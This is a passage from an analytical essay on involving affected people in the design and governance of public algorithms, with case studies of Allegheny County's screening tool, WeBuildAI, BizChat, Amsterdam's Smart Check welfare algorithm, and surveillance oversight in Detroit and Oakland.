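Some affected people, such as small children and people who haven't been born, can't take part at all. Goodin says that a guardian for such people needs the knowledge to work out what their interests are and the will to act on them when the guardian's own interests differ. People usually look for both in close family or friends. The same two conditions are a good test of any proxy.

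Many of the proxies that Delgado and colleagues describe represent people who could have spoken for themselves. Actors trained to play patients helped explore needs for a health counselling bot. One interviewee relied on policymakers to summarise what affected users were saying, and another used company employees who shared a background with the target group. Such employees may well notice things their colleagues miss, but someone who grew up poor and now works at a technology firm no longer waits for benefit payments and has an employer who wants the product to succeed.

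Designers have also used models as proxies for affected people. In one method, people compare pairs of possible outcomes, such as two ways of allocating a resource, and a model learns to predict their choices. The model then votes for them in cases they never see. A researcher on one such project explained that people couldn't vote a hundred times a day. But participants' views changed while they were making the comparisons. Someone might begin by wanting resources to stay close to home and then start to consider poverty elsewhere. A model trained on the early answers would keep voting for a view the person no longer held.

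Simulating participants requires even less from real people. Some researchers now use language models to generate the kind of data they would get from interviewing users. The benefits city could question a thousand simulated applicants overnight for very little money. The answers might include many complaints that real applicants have put in writing, but would be unlikely to include that one branch office loses letters if nobody has written that down. Even a simulation that reproduced the average answer exactly could miss rare cases, which are a main reason to ask affected people.

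A simulated applicant also has no rent money to lose, and nobody has authorised it to speak for real applicants. The city could reasonably use one to practise its interview questions, but if the city counted the answers as participation, it would be claiming to have heard from people it never contacted.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County's screening tool shows how hard it can be to establish who spoke for whom. Its scores help call screeners and supervisors decide how to respond to a report, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. A family gets a score because someone else reported it by phone. Its members have not applied for anything, but the score can change their lives and the county has authority over them, so they would have a claim to a say under either principle.

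The county says it sought one from the community, partly through its six project meetings. A public-records request in MuckRock's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool RFP Responses and Development Materials* describes early meetings with key external stakeholders and funders, and three open community meetings that involved more than 30 stakeholder groups. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), a process evaluation, reports that stakeholders were still positive about the tool after its launch, though one service provider wanted to know what the "disaster plan" was.

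The county also has some evidence that the tool helps. Auckland University of Technology's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, a page from the lead developer's university, summarises an independent evaluation that Stanford researchers completed in 2019. The evaluation found that the tool improved the identification of children in need of services and was associated with a modest fall in racial disparities in case openings. A later study by Cheng and colleagues examined the earlier decision to investigate a call. The algorithm alone produced a gap of 20% between Black and white children, which the workers' own judgement reduced to 9%. Results like Stanford's don't show whether families would have chosen the same aims or accepted the same use of their records, though the county could reasonably argue that such results matter more to a child in danger than who attended a meeting.

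Pandey and Saxena's *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* looks instead at who took part, drawing on 22 documents about three American cases, including eight about Allegheny. The process evaluation lists the external stakeholders as department staff, caseworkers, supervisors, agency leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document names affected families as participants. The evaluation does record a discussion of whether the tool would collect or share new data about families. The presenters replied that it used only data the county already had. Research with affected families, which the documents leave out, had raised the more basic objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of maltreatment. The paper attributes such gaps to a "legibility trap", in which agencies record only the input that fits their categories.

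The county could answer that these professionals were standing in for the children. This is a serious argument, because parents usually guard a child's interests, and here the parent may be under suspicion. A panel of parents who had been investigated would know a great deal about false alarms but much less about children the county failed to protect. By Goodin's test, caseworkers and judges have much of the knowledge that a guardian needs. Their will is less certain, since they work for the agencies whose decisions are in question, and service providers may depend on the county for contracts. Adults who were the subject of a hotline call as children could speak about both kinds of error, but even a good proxy for the children doesn't speak for the parents.

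The county has involved families in another project, Hello Baby, a programme that uses data to identify families and offer them support. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Community Engagement* (2020) describes how the programme was developed. From 2017, the department held discussions with groups of families and with professionals, and it lists feedback sessions with families who had received community prevention services. It says that all input was incorporated, which is hard to believe if any participants disagreed. Still, the record shows that the county could find families to consult and document the meetings. The lack of a similar record for the screening tool is some evidence that families had little part in its development, though the county began that project earlier and may have learned from it.

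It isn't proof, because a parent may have attended an open meeting without being recorded. Families' views also reached at least one of the developers through research, since Rhema Vaithianathan, who was part of the winning bid to build the tool, co-authored the 2019 study of affected families from which Pandey and Saxena take the objection about poverty. By then, the first version of the tool had been in use for more than two years. Interviews with the developers and families, or minutes of the six meetings, might show who attended and what they said. The MuckRock request asked for the minutes, but none of the eight Allegheny documents in the study is a set of minutes.

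## Affected people as co-designers and evaluators

Even full minutes of Allegheny's six meetings would leave part of premise 1 untested, because a parent can attend a meeting and speak well without changing anything. Affected people's knowledge of a system can improve a rollout only if it reaches the builders and changes what they build.

Co-designers and evaluators can influence a system, but they have no authority over its release unless somebody also gives them a part in that decision. In the city benefits example, the woman who sublets a room has influence if what she tells the developers leads them to stop treating a missing lease as a warning sign. Officials alone may still decide whether the district pilot begins. A claimants' representative who can veto the pilot has authority, but may never learn enough about the program to notice the lease rule.

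To show that participants influenced a system, a study has to record what the developers had planned, what participants told them and what they then changed. Showing that participation did better than expert work is much harder, because the study also has to show that the developers would not have made the same change on their own. Neither of the two projects described next, WeBuildAI and BizChat, attempted this comparison.

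### Building an algorithm from people's judgements

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, passes on food that shops and canteens cannot use before it expires. A donor calls, a dispatcher picks a shelter, pantry or other organisation, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day one dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Dispatchers tended to pick organisations that came easily to mind, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted a program to recommend recipients, but its staff were unsure how much further volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

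In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved settle that trade-off. They started with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one: three of the charity's employees, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Fifteen completed every individual session over about a year and were paid 10 dollars an hour.

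Nobody who eats the food took part. The researchers explained that a pantry's clients usually don't know where its food comes from, and that the charity, for privacy reasons, had no contact details for them. Pantry staff, who know their clients, stood in for them, but a client might have mentioned problems that drivers and pantry managers don't see, such as food that arrives too late in the day to cook.

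The researchers first chose the factors that the program would consider, using those that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews and for which reliable data existed. These included travel time, the organisation's size, the poverty rate and income in its clients' neighbourhood, and how recently it had received a donation. Participants could decide how much each factor mattered but could not add a new one at this point.

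Each participant then looked at 40 to 50 pairs of randomly generated recipients and said which one should get the donation. One pair might consist of a pantry ten minutes away, in an area with 10% poverty, and another 30 minutes away, in an area with 40% poverty. From the answers, the researchers' software estimated a set of weights for each person. The score that person *i* gives to a recipient is

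μᵢ(x) = βᵢ₁x₁ + βᵢ₂x₂ + …

where each *x* is one factor, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and each *β* is the weight that the person puts on it. Suppose a volunteer's weights are −2 for travel time and +3 for poverty, and that 60 minutes and 60% each count as 1. The near pantry scores −2 × 0.17 + 3 × 0.17, or about 0.17. The far one scores −2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.67, or about 1. The model therefore sends the food to the far pantry.

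People don't answer such questions perfectly consistently, so the model adds a normally distributed random error to each score. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the chance that the volunteer picks the far pantry is Φ(0.83/√2), or about 72%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The software looks for the weights that best fit the person's answers.

In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. They later answered 50 new comparisons, saw how well each model predicted their answers, and chose the one they thought represented them better. Ten of the 15 chose the model trained on their comparisons, and five chose their own rules. For the 14 people with complete results, the figures Lee and colleagues report average 83% correct predictions for the trained models and 78% for the rules. The trained models ranged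 from 94% down to 56%, barely better than chance. One pantry director's trained model predicted his answers better than his rules did, by 90% to 76%, but he kept his rules because he thought policy should come from principles and not from reactions to single cases.

How people were asked changed their answers. When one of the charity's employees compared pairs of options, she thought of real deliveries and gave most weight to practical matters such as travel time. When she wrote rules, she gave more weight to poverty and income. She picked the model trained on her comparisons as more realistic than her rules, but it is hard to say which of the two reflected her real view.

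For each new donation, every model then ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines these rankings as votes using the *Borda rule*. With three recipients, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. On average, the participants gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's employees, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because only three employees took part, each employee's model counted about five times as much as the model of someone from a recipient organisation.

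These weights can decide who gets the food. For example, they would decide which of three pantries receives a donation if the models of all employees and donors ranked the pantries from nearest to farthest, and the models of all recipient organisations and volunteers ranked them from farthest to nearest.

| Pantry | Points if all 23 models count equally | Points with the participants' weights |
|---|---|---|
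| Near | 18 | 114 |
| Middle | 23 | 100 |
| Far | **28** | 86 |
| Winner | Far | Near |

The participants chose the weights knowingly, and 13 of 15 gave the employees the most because they felt employees run the operation and know it best. Even so, people from outside the charity gave nearly half of the influence back to it. A dispatcher also makes the final choice from a list of twelve recommendations, which shows how each group's models ranked them.

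The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had distributed between March and August 2018. The median organisation would have received four donations instead of two. The median poverty rate in recipients' neighbourhoods would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have dropped from 6.15 to 5.5 miles. The Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation receives the same number of donations and 100 if one receives them all, would have fallen from 68 to 42.

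This result is stronger evidence for the algorithm than for participation. Picking recipients at random brought the Gini index down to 32, so much of the improvement in evenness came from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. Unlike random choice, the algorithm favoured poorer areas, but developers might have achieved this on their own by giving poverty a large weight. The study compared the algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with a program designed by experts alone.

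The test was also retrospective. The researchers kept to opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepts, but old records cannot show whether a volunteer would have signed up for a different drive. They built their tool into the charity's software and said field deployment was the next step, so the published results include no live use.

A smaller finding is better evidence for premise 1. The volunteers' models varied a lot, and some gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time, although the charity's staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. One employee concluded that she might have been hearing mainly from the people who complained. The employees also discovered that some of them favoured mid-sized organisations and others large ones. Nobody could have learned this from the donation records, which showed only what dispatchers had done.

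*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a method for distributing a public budget among projects, used in a case where citizens' choices affected real spending. A committee of citizens first defined the fields in which projects should have an impact. These fields became parameters of the algorithm and helped determine which projects received money. Each participant also got a receipt that listed how the algorithm had spent their share of the virtual budget. The food charity's participants could see how their group had ranked a recipient, but no donation depended on that ranking yet.

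### BizChat in live use

When people can already use a co-designed system, they find faults while trying to get something done, which provides another kind of evidence. *Towards Designing for Resilience* (Romero Lauro, Gautam and Kotturi, 2026) describes BizChat, a web application from the same city that uses language models to help small business owners write a business plan. Lenders and grant programmes often require one, and many owners have never written one. The researchers introduced BizChat at Prototype PGH, a feminist makerspace that offers shared tools and support for new businesses.

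Much of BizChat's design comes from four earlier workshops on generative AI with local business owners. Some owners had trouble typing or managing files, so BizChat accepts dictation at every step and exports a finished document in a standard format. Owners also said they had no time for training courses, so explanations appear inside the tool when a user needs them. Others were anxious about falling behind with new technology, and the researchers responded by having BizChat start from the owner's business and goals. Each of these features is easy to trace to a problem the owners had, but the researchers decided how to solve it.

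BizChat's rollout was gradual, starting with one session of the makerspace's business programme in January 2025. It was well received, and the researchers were invited to hold three more workshops that summer. By August, 48 people had used it. Users could opt out of data collection and still use the whole tool, and 18 did. The usage data therefore cover 30 people, 21 of whom came through the workshops and nine through word of mouth. The researchers also interviewed eight workshop participants and two people who support entrepreneurs.

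Users liked BizChat's speed. Two said that writing a plan had once taken them six months and now took an hour or less, and one of them, a jewellery designer, used her draft in a successful application to a large fashion event. But participants also noticed wrong product descriptions and market analyses that didn't match their customers. A business adviser warned that BizChat seemed to make up information it couldn't find on an owner's website, and she feared that nobody would challenge it because it sounded convincing.

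Another fault came from letting BizChat skip its questions when an owner's website contains enough information, a feature that was meant to help. BizChat normally asks these questions before it writes a draft, which makes owners think about their customers and plans. A designer with fifteen years in business who received a complete plan at once felt less ownership of it. The 20 users with suitable data made an average of 0.77 manual edits after the first draft, so some of BizChat's mistakes probably stayed in unless people corrected their plans later in another program.

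Romero Lauro and colleagues deliberately built no automated evaluation and asked their community partners to check whether the generated plans were practical, so there is no developers' score to show whether these users caught problems that testing would have missed. Engineers would also have expected a language model to invent facts. The loss of reflection among owners with good websites is harder to predict without seeing people use the tool, and it led the researchers to recommend "productive friction", meaning that a tool should sometimes slow its user down.

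Eighteen users, more than a third of the total, refused, which limits what anyone can conclude. As in tests under Article 61 of the AI Act, the people who refuse may be those who most distrust the tool, and the study can't show how they fared with it. Of those who agreed, only ten answered the survey before writing a plan, and only four answered the one afterwards. Birhane and colleagues note that abstaining can be a form of participation, but designers can't learn what to fix from a refusal given without a reason.

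### Assessments, tests and reports

Evaluators can also look for problems before anybody depends on a system. In a *community-centred impact assessment*, an organisation asks people likely to be affected by a system what they expect to go wrong. The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (May 2026) sets out a procedure for city staff without a large technical team. The research institute Data & Society developed it with the GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies.

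The staff first contact local organisations and plan two sessions with each group. The first is a 90-minute introduction to AI, because people find it hard to discuss an AI system if they have never heard how one works. In the second, the staff present the system for ten minutes or more, then listen for an hour to the group's hopes, expectations and concerns. They analyse what people said, write a report and preferably publish it. The guide's requirements include interpreters, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the local organisation, all of which affect who can come.

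The toolkit recommends involving affected people while the problem is still open and nobody has chosen a product. At that point, housing-benefit applicants could suggest that the city rewrite a confusing form instead of buying a program to catch the mistakes it causes. The city can also hold sessions before it invites bids, during a pilot, when it assesses the pilot and after full deployment. Applicants can contribute different information at different stages, for example by warning before the pilot that a six-week delay would make some families lose their flat, and reporting afterwards whether that happened.

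As the toolkit acknowledges, this kind of discussion doesn't measure anything, so it can complement technical tests but not replace them. The guide draws on 18 months of trials at Data & Society's Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab but reports no faults that the method uncovered. Young, who directs the lab's projects, argues that input from affected communities steers development towards problems that exist in practice. The rewritten form shows how this could happen, but a guide can't show how often it does.

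Communities can also write the tests. Affected people can help choose the cases, decide the correct answers and set how the system's responses are scored. Members of a tenants' association might invent 50 applications based on their own lives, such as one from a waiter whose tips arrive in cash or a couple with different surnames on their lease. They would also say which ones a reasonable caseworker should pay without delay. Unlike the test on closed files, this test doesn't depend on the caseworkers' old decisions.

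The test depends on the tenants, who may forget cases or disagree about them, and it is a poor measure of how often errors occur. The tenants picked difficult cases on purpose, so a program that wrongly flags 20 of the 50 applications would not have a 40% error rate in normal use. To estimate the harm, the city would need to know how common each kind of case is. Suppose 200 of the 40,000 households sublet, and the program wrongly flags 40% of realistic subletting cases. About 80 families would then wait for their rent money. The developers also shouldn't see all the cases in advance, because they could adjust the program to pass these 50 and still fail on others.

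*Public red-teaming* relies less on a fixed list. Organisers invite people to try to make the system fail in any way they can think of and to record what they did. The city could let people spend an afternoon typing invented applications into a copy of the program, without putting anyone's rent at risk.

Who comes to a test session matters more than how many people come. Suppose the program fails only on applications that combine two surnames with a missing lease, and that any one visitor has a 2% chance of trying this. Fifty visitors who try one application each have a 64% chance of finding the fault (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Five people who are in this situation themselves, each with a 50% chance of entering their own details, have a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵). Computer science students would probably find cleverer ways to break the program, but they might miss this one. If the program screens for fraud,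 visitors might also learn how to get past it, so the city might publish the mistaken flags they find but not the loopholes.

These methods rely on invented cases and on what people expect, while *harm reporting* collects what happens to real people during a stage. The city could give every applicant in the pilot district a phone number and a short form, and have somebody outside the benefits office review the reports. Birhane and colleagues mention a related tool, Turkopticon, which workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks use to evaluate their employers and support one another, so a warning can help other workers even if nobody in charge reads it.

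Reports are a poor basis for a stopping rule, however. Suppose the program flags 400 families and 60 of them, or 15%, have waited over a month for money they were owed. That is three times the city's limit of 5%. If only one in ten of those families complains, the city hears of six cases, or 1.5%, and the pilot continues. The city should therefore take waiting times from its own payment records and use the reports for things the records leave out, such as a landlord who has begun to ask when the tenant is leaving.

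### What two surveys of practice found

WeBuildAI involved its participants more than most projects do. In the 80 papers that Delgado and colleagues analysed, participants most often commented on a system's appearance and explanations. Every project let participants help shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the type of model, the factors it uses, its objective or the score at which it acts. Similarly, only eight involved participants to shape the system's scope and purpose.

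Of the 68 projects that collected people's preferences or values, through methods such as surveys, interviews and role play, 57 did so only once. Three of the 80 projects involved community members from beginning to end. None asked community members early on how the participation should work or let them decide against using AI.

The last finding is partly a result of how the papers were selected. Delgado and colleagues searched the digital library of the ACM, a computing society, and leading AI conferences for papers about designing an AI system with participatory techniques. If participants had persuaded a team to drop AI at the first meeting, the team would have had no AI system to write a paper about. However, the interviews also support the finding. Researchers said that sponsors, company targets and short funding periods left only the question of how to use AI open to discussion.

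They also described how participants' knowledge can get lost before it reaches the engineers. In many teams, user experience specialists talked to the participants and passed on what they learned to the engineers. One researcher reported hardly speaking to the participants at all. A specialist who hears "they always ask me for a lease" may well translate it into a change to the model, but may also file it as a complaint about the form.

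Participation looks much better at first in *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026). The most common types among its 131 projects are community-led initiatives (39), co-design (26) and participatory governance (22), while only six are public consultations. The distribution below counts each project at every stage where its documents mention participation.

| Stage | Projects | Share of 131 |
|---|---|---|
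| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

The two surveys' findings conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys covered different cases. Delgado and colleagues included papers that described participatory techniques, regardless of what the participants could achieve. Mushkani required a documented way for affected stakeholders, community representatives or frontline practitioners to influence decisions, and excluded projects that had only tested a product on users. This rule excludes much of the consultation that is common in the other survey. It also allows projects where caseworkers had influence and applicants had none.

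The sources differ too. Mushkani started from an existing collection of 95 projects and added cases from research and practice, including public registers of algorithms and community-run language projects. Such registers and language projects are governance arrangements, whereas a computing conference mostly publishes papers about building things. He searched mainly in English and German, and half of his projects are in North America or Europe. He warns that the collection is not a census, and he gives 25 of the 131 records the lowest of his three evidence grades.

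Both surveys find that affected people rarely work on the model itself. They may still influence it, because whoever defines the problem can determine much of what follows. Applicants who persuade the city to look for underpaid families as well as overpaid ones change the program more than they would by adjusting a weight. But a record that people took part in defining the problem shows only where they could have had influence. Neither survey measured whether participation made the systems work better.

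### Participation-washing

Organisers can benefit from participation even if nothing changes. A city can hold a meeting and then say it listened, and a company can save money by having users label its data. Critics call this *participation-washing*. As Mushkani summarises it, communities supply data or legitimacy but get no real influence on decisions and no benefit in return. Mona Sloane and colleagues, whose argument both surveys take up, distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

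One researcher whom Delgado and colleagues interviewed admitted that by "participatory" they often meant two hours, but called that "better than nothing". The same researcher thought full participation was impossible because people would have to come to the office and make every decision with the team. Delgado and colleagues regard this as a straw man, because people can participate for more than two hours without coming in every working day. They also don't think participants should own every project, but they ask teams to specify beforehand how much say people will have over which decisions.

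They also reject the claim that some participation is always better than none. It can exploit those who take part, strengthen the people who already dominate a community, or replace something better. Whether a two-hour session helps depends on what would have happened without it. If it reveals the problem with missing leases, subletters get their rent on time, even if the city held the session only for publicity. If the city then cites the session to turn down a tenants' association's request for an independent test, applicants may be worse off than with no session at all.

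WeBuildAI is a useful case because it holds up fairly well. Participants influenced the algorithm, and the researchers can show how much. Participants were also paid, though 10 dollars an hour isn't much for a year's cooperation. But every participant said the charity's openness had increased their trust in it and in the algorithm, even though the algorithm had not allocated any real donations. One donor judged the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. A charity with a bad algorithm could also earn trust this way if its researchers were friendly.

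One volunteer, by contrast, trusted the charity less after she saw that the employees' models gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed to it. The researchers probably would not have shown her the employees' models if they had only wanted approval.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also reuses the participants' answers in new experiments, with permission from the original researchers. It uses 45 comparisons from each of 19 participants. The participants may have agreed to such uses, and this one seems unlikely to hurt them. But it shows how easily people's contributions to one decision can become data for another without anyone asking them again.

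Mushkani answers the charge by demanding better records. A project that claims to be participatory should state at which stage people took part, who they were as a group, which decisions they could influence and how their input became a decision. The benefits city, for example, might record that twelve subletters reviewed the warning signs after the test on closed files, and that the developers removed the missing lease from the list. Anyone could then check the claim against the program. Mushkani grants that good records don't settle whether the participation was adequate. A city could keep flawless records of a process in which applicants chose only the wording of the letter telling them their rent money will be late.

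## Affected people as decision-makers: advice, consent and veto

Applicants who choose the wording of a letter have no say in whether the city sends it. This falls short of Premise 6, which requires that what affected people say can change or stop the rollout. To stop it, they need either authority at the gate or an official willing to act on what they say.

### What each kind of authority allows

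Advice lets affected people express their views, and a veto lets them stop a decision. Consent can be individual or collective. Under *individual consent*, officials need each person's permission to use the system on that person. Under *collective consent*, they need permission from a group, which decides by vote or through representatives, and its decision also binds members who disagreed.

How much such a right is worth depends on who can override the answer and on what happens if nobody answers.

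| Authority | Who can override it | What silence means |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The officials who asked for it | They go ahead |
| Individual consent | Nobody, unless the law makes an exception | No, for that person |
| Collective consent | An arbitrator or court, if the rules name one | No, for everybody |
| Veto | An arbitrator or higher body, if the rules name one | Yes |

Suppose the benefits city writes to a claimants' association in July about extending the program to a second district. The association's two volunteers are on holiday, and nobody answers before the gate on 1 August. If the association can only advise, or has a veto it hasn't used, the city goes ahead. The rollout waits only if the city needs the association's consent. A consent requirement therefore protects people who are too busy or poorly organised to object in time, which a veto does not.

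Individual consent protects only the applicant who refuses. The program still screens everyone else, and a landlord who depends on a tenant's rent is not asked for consent at all. Applicants also need a reasonable alternative. If the only other option is a paper form that takes ten weeks, nearly everyone will agree to the program.

Advisory rights also vary in strength. A Dutch ordinance in Gemeenteblad (2025), the municipal gazette, requires a district's executive to follow its committee's majority advice if the advice fits the city's policies and budget. The executive may depart from it only in writing and for very weighty reasons. The council that advised Amsterdam on its welfare algorithm had a weaker advisory right.

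### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and the payment may be late. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a report by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

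In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the first screening. The final version scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and sent those that scored above a cut-off to the investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more of the serious errors. It projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year and expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

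The city had to consult its Participation Council, which Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2015) established and governed. The council had up to 15 members. At least a third of the seats were for welfare clients sitting as individuals, and the rest were for organisations that represented clients. The mayor and aldermen had to explicitly consider the council's advice, but they could decide against it. The council had four weeks to answer a request, could extend this once by another four, and lost its chance to advise if it missed the deadline. The ordinance also required the city to ensure that council work didn't disadvantage members in their dealings with the welfare office, an important protection for people who criticise the office that pays them.

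City staff presented Smart Check to the council in late 2021 but failed to win its support in two more meetings. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists the council's reasons. The council considered variables such as year of birth discriminatory. It also thought it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities, and its letter put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Finally, it objected that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

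The developers removed age and other variables that might lead to discrimination, and continued. In May 2022 they tested the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyzed the city's data and found that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens.

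That result depends on how one measures bias. The city used the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. But among the applicants the model flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. By this measure, the model was biased against Dutch people. The city chose the first measure because it shows who bears the burden of needless investigations. That choice is reasonable, but it depends on values, and welfare applicants could have made it as well as data scientists could.

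To correct the bias, the developers gave less weight in training to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had made a serious error, and more weight to those in which a non-Western applicant had made none. The difference between nationalities nearly disappeared, and the city went on to a live pilot. Elected city council members learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month in which officials had originally planned to start it.

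The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. Openresearch.amsterdam dates it from April to August 2023, the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry from April to July, and Lighthouse Reports from June to August. In late November, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The city council agreed with him on 17 April 2024.

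### Two accounts of the pilot

The city and the journalists agree on why the project ended but describe the pilot's results quite differently.

| Question | The city's account | The journalists' account |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model better than caseworkers? | It appeared to be | Its flags were hardly more often correct |
| Did it reduce the burden on applicants? | It wrongly flagged fewer people | It led to more investigations |
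| Was it biased? | The analysis was inconclusive | It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others |

The city could have settled the first question by having caseworkers screen the same applications independently. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the city had no other decisions from the same months to compare with the model's. The Pulitzer Center article mentions that people also reviewed each application at the same time, but this may refer to the employees who checked the applications the model flagged.

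The two accounts may both be right about bias. The journalists could have measured a real difference in the pilot while the city remained unsure whether the model would go on producing it. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean about 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged. Even if the model treated both sexes alike, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the figures would be about 195 women and 160 men, and chance would produce a gap at least that large only about 3% of the time.

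The journalists could not run their tests themselves because privacy law kept the city from sharing individual records. The city ran the tests and sent them the totals. When it repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not fully reproduce its own results. Still, Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the figures, which largely agree with the city's internal reports. The figures are also more specific than the city's public account, which doesn't explain how the model performed better. In the register entry, last changed in September 2025, the city still states that the model treats groups more equally than caseworkers do on almost all sensitive characteristics, although the entry marks the algorithm as out of use.

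The cut-off score was probably part of the problem. More than half of the past cases in the training data were labelled worth investigating, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A model trained on such data will flag too many people, and the city could have raised the cut-off to flag fewer. It had no equally simple remedy for the bias. The model had been biased against men and foreigners in the earlier test, and was now biased against women and Dutch nationals.

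### Whether the gate worked or the city ignored the advice

The pilot led the alderman to stop Smart Check. The city had required that the system not discriminate, and officials couldn't show that it met this condition. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about twelve more months of testing. The city had already spent roughly half a million euros, and such spending often makes officials reluctant to stop a project.

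The Participation Council's advice had a more limited effect. The council asked the city not to run such an experiment, but the pilot began thirteen months later, and the alderman ended it only after another seven months. The council had objected to the whole project, but the developers treated its advice as a list of faults to fix. They removed year of birth, which answered one objection.

If the pilot had found equal error rates for every group, Smart Check would have met the alderman's condition and might well have gone into regular use. The council's objections about proportionality and democratic control would have been just as strong, because they did not depend on error rates. The city's test before regular use covered bias but not whether it should profile welfare applicants at all.

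It is also unclear how much the council contributed to the final decision. The alderman's reason matches the council's first objection, and Openresearch.amsterdam credits citizen participation with a crucial role during development. But Hans de Zwart, a researcher who advised the city, had also recommended earlier that November that the project end. Officials also remembered the national childcare benefits scandal, in which the government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021. The alderman might have stopped a possibly discriminatory algorithm even without hearing from the council. So although Smart Check is good evidence that advice can change a system, it is weak evidence that advice can stop one.

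The council didn't last much longer. On 12 December 2023, the mayor and aldermen proposed repealing the council's ordinance, and the city council did so in January 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024) attributes the repeal to an evaluation that found the system wasn't working properly. It doesn't mention Smart Check, and the timing alone doesn't prove a connection. For about a year after the repeal, the city consulted client organisations without an ordinance.

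A new advisory council followed in February 2025. Under Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the mayor and aldermen appoint its six to twelve members, and it too can only advise. Former members of the Participation Council cannot join. The official reason is to give others a turn, but the rule also excludes everyone who had experience of questioning an algorithm. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) later opened the council to people the city judges to have relevant experience, while aiming for at least six clients or representatives. The new council gets more help than the old one, including support with writing its advice, but its existence and membership still depend on the government it advises.

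### Detroit and Oakland

The Detroit police started using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract they had signed without public input or the city council's approval, so residents began without even an advisory role. A coalition of civil rights groups campaigned against it, and on 29 September 2020 the council considered whether to extend the contract. According to *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, the organiser Tawana Petty told the council that the technology was racially biased and that mostly white cities were banning it while Detroit used it on Black residents. Councilmember James Tate answered that victims of crime wanted the police to have every available tool, and the council extended the contract.

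The campaign did win a law in 2021 that requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology. In "exigent circumstances", however, the police can continue or expand surveillance without that approval, and they decide what counts as exigent. Petty warned that they could extend such an exception repeatedly. Some exception is reasonable, because a council can't hold a hearing while officers are searching for a kidnapped child. But the city could have let a judge declare the emergency and limited each exception to a few days.

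Oakland's council may approve surveillance technology only after it has considered the recommendation of a Privacy Advisory Commission and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. The council needn't follow the recommendation, so the commission's role is advisory and the elected council holds the veto over the police. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* overstates the commission's power when it describes this arrangement as a "binding no".

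Even this right takes work to exercise. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to obtain information from city departments. In 2021 a lawsuit alleged that the police and the City Attorney's Office had failed to provide documents the commission had requested. The council itself hasn't been hostile to surveillance. Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026) reports that it voted 7–1 in December 2025 to keep a network of nearly 300 cameras that track vehicles. By late August 2026 the city had still not executed the contract.

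### The legibility trap

*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* draws on these cases to explain why so much participation changes so little, through what it calls a "legibility trap". An agency can account only for what it has recorded, and it chooses the categories for its records before anyone speaks, for example by counting meetings or sorting comments by topic. The input that would constrain it most, such as a demand not to use the system at all, doesn't fit those categories and goes unrecorded. If this is right, friendlier meetings and more detailed records won't help, because the agency has still chosen the categories in advance.

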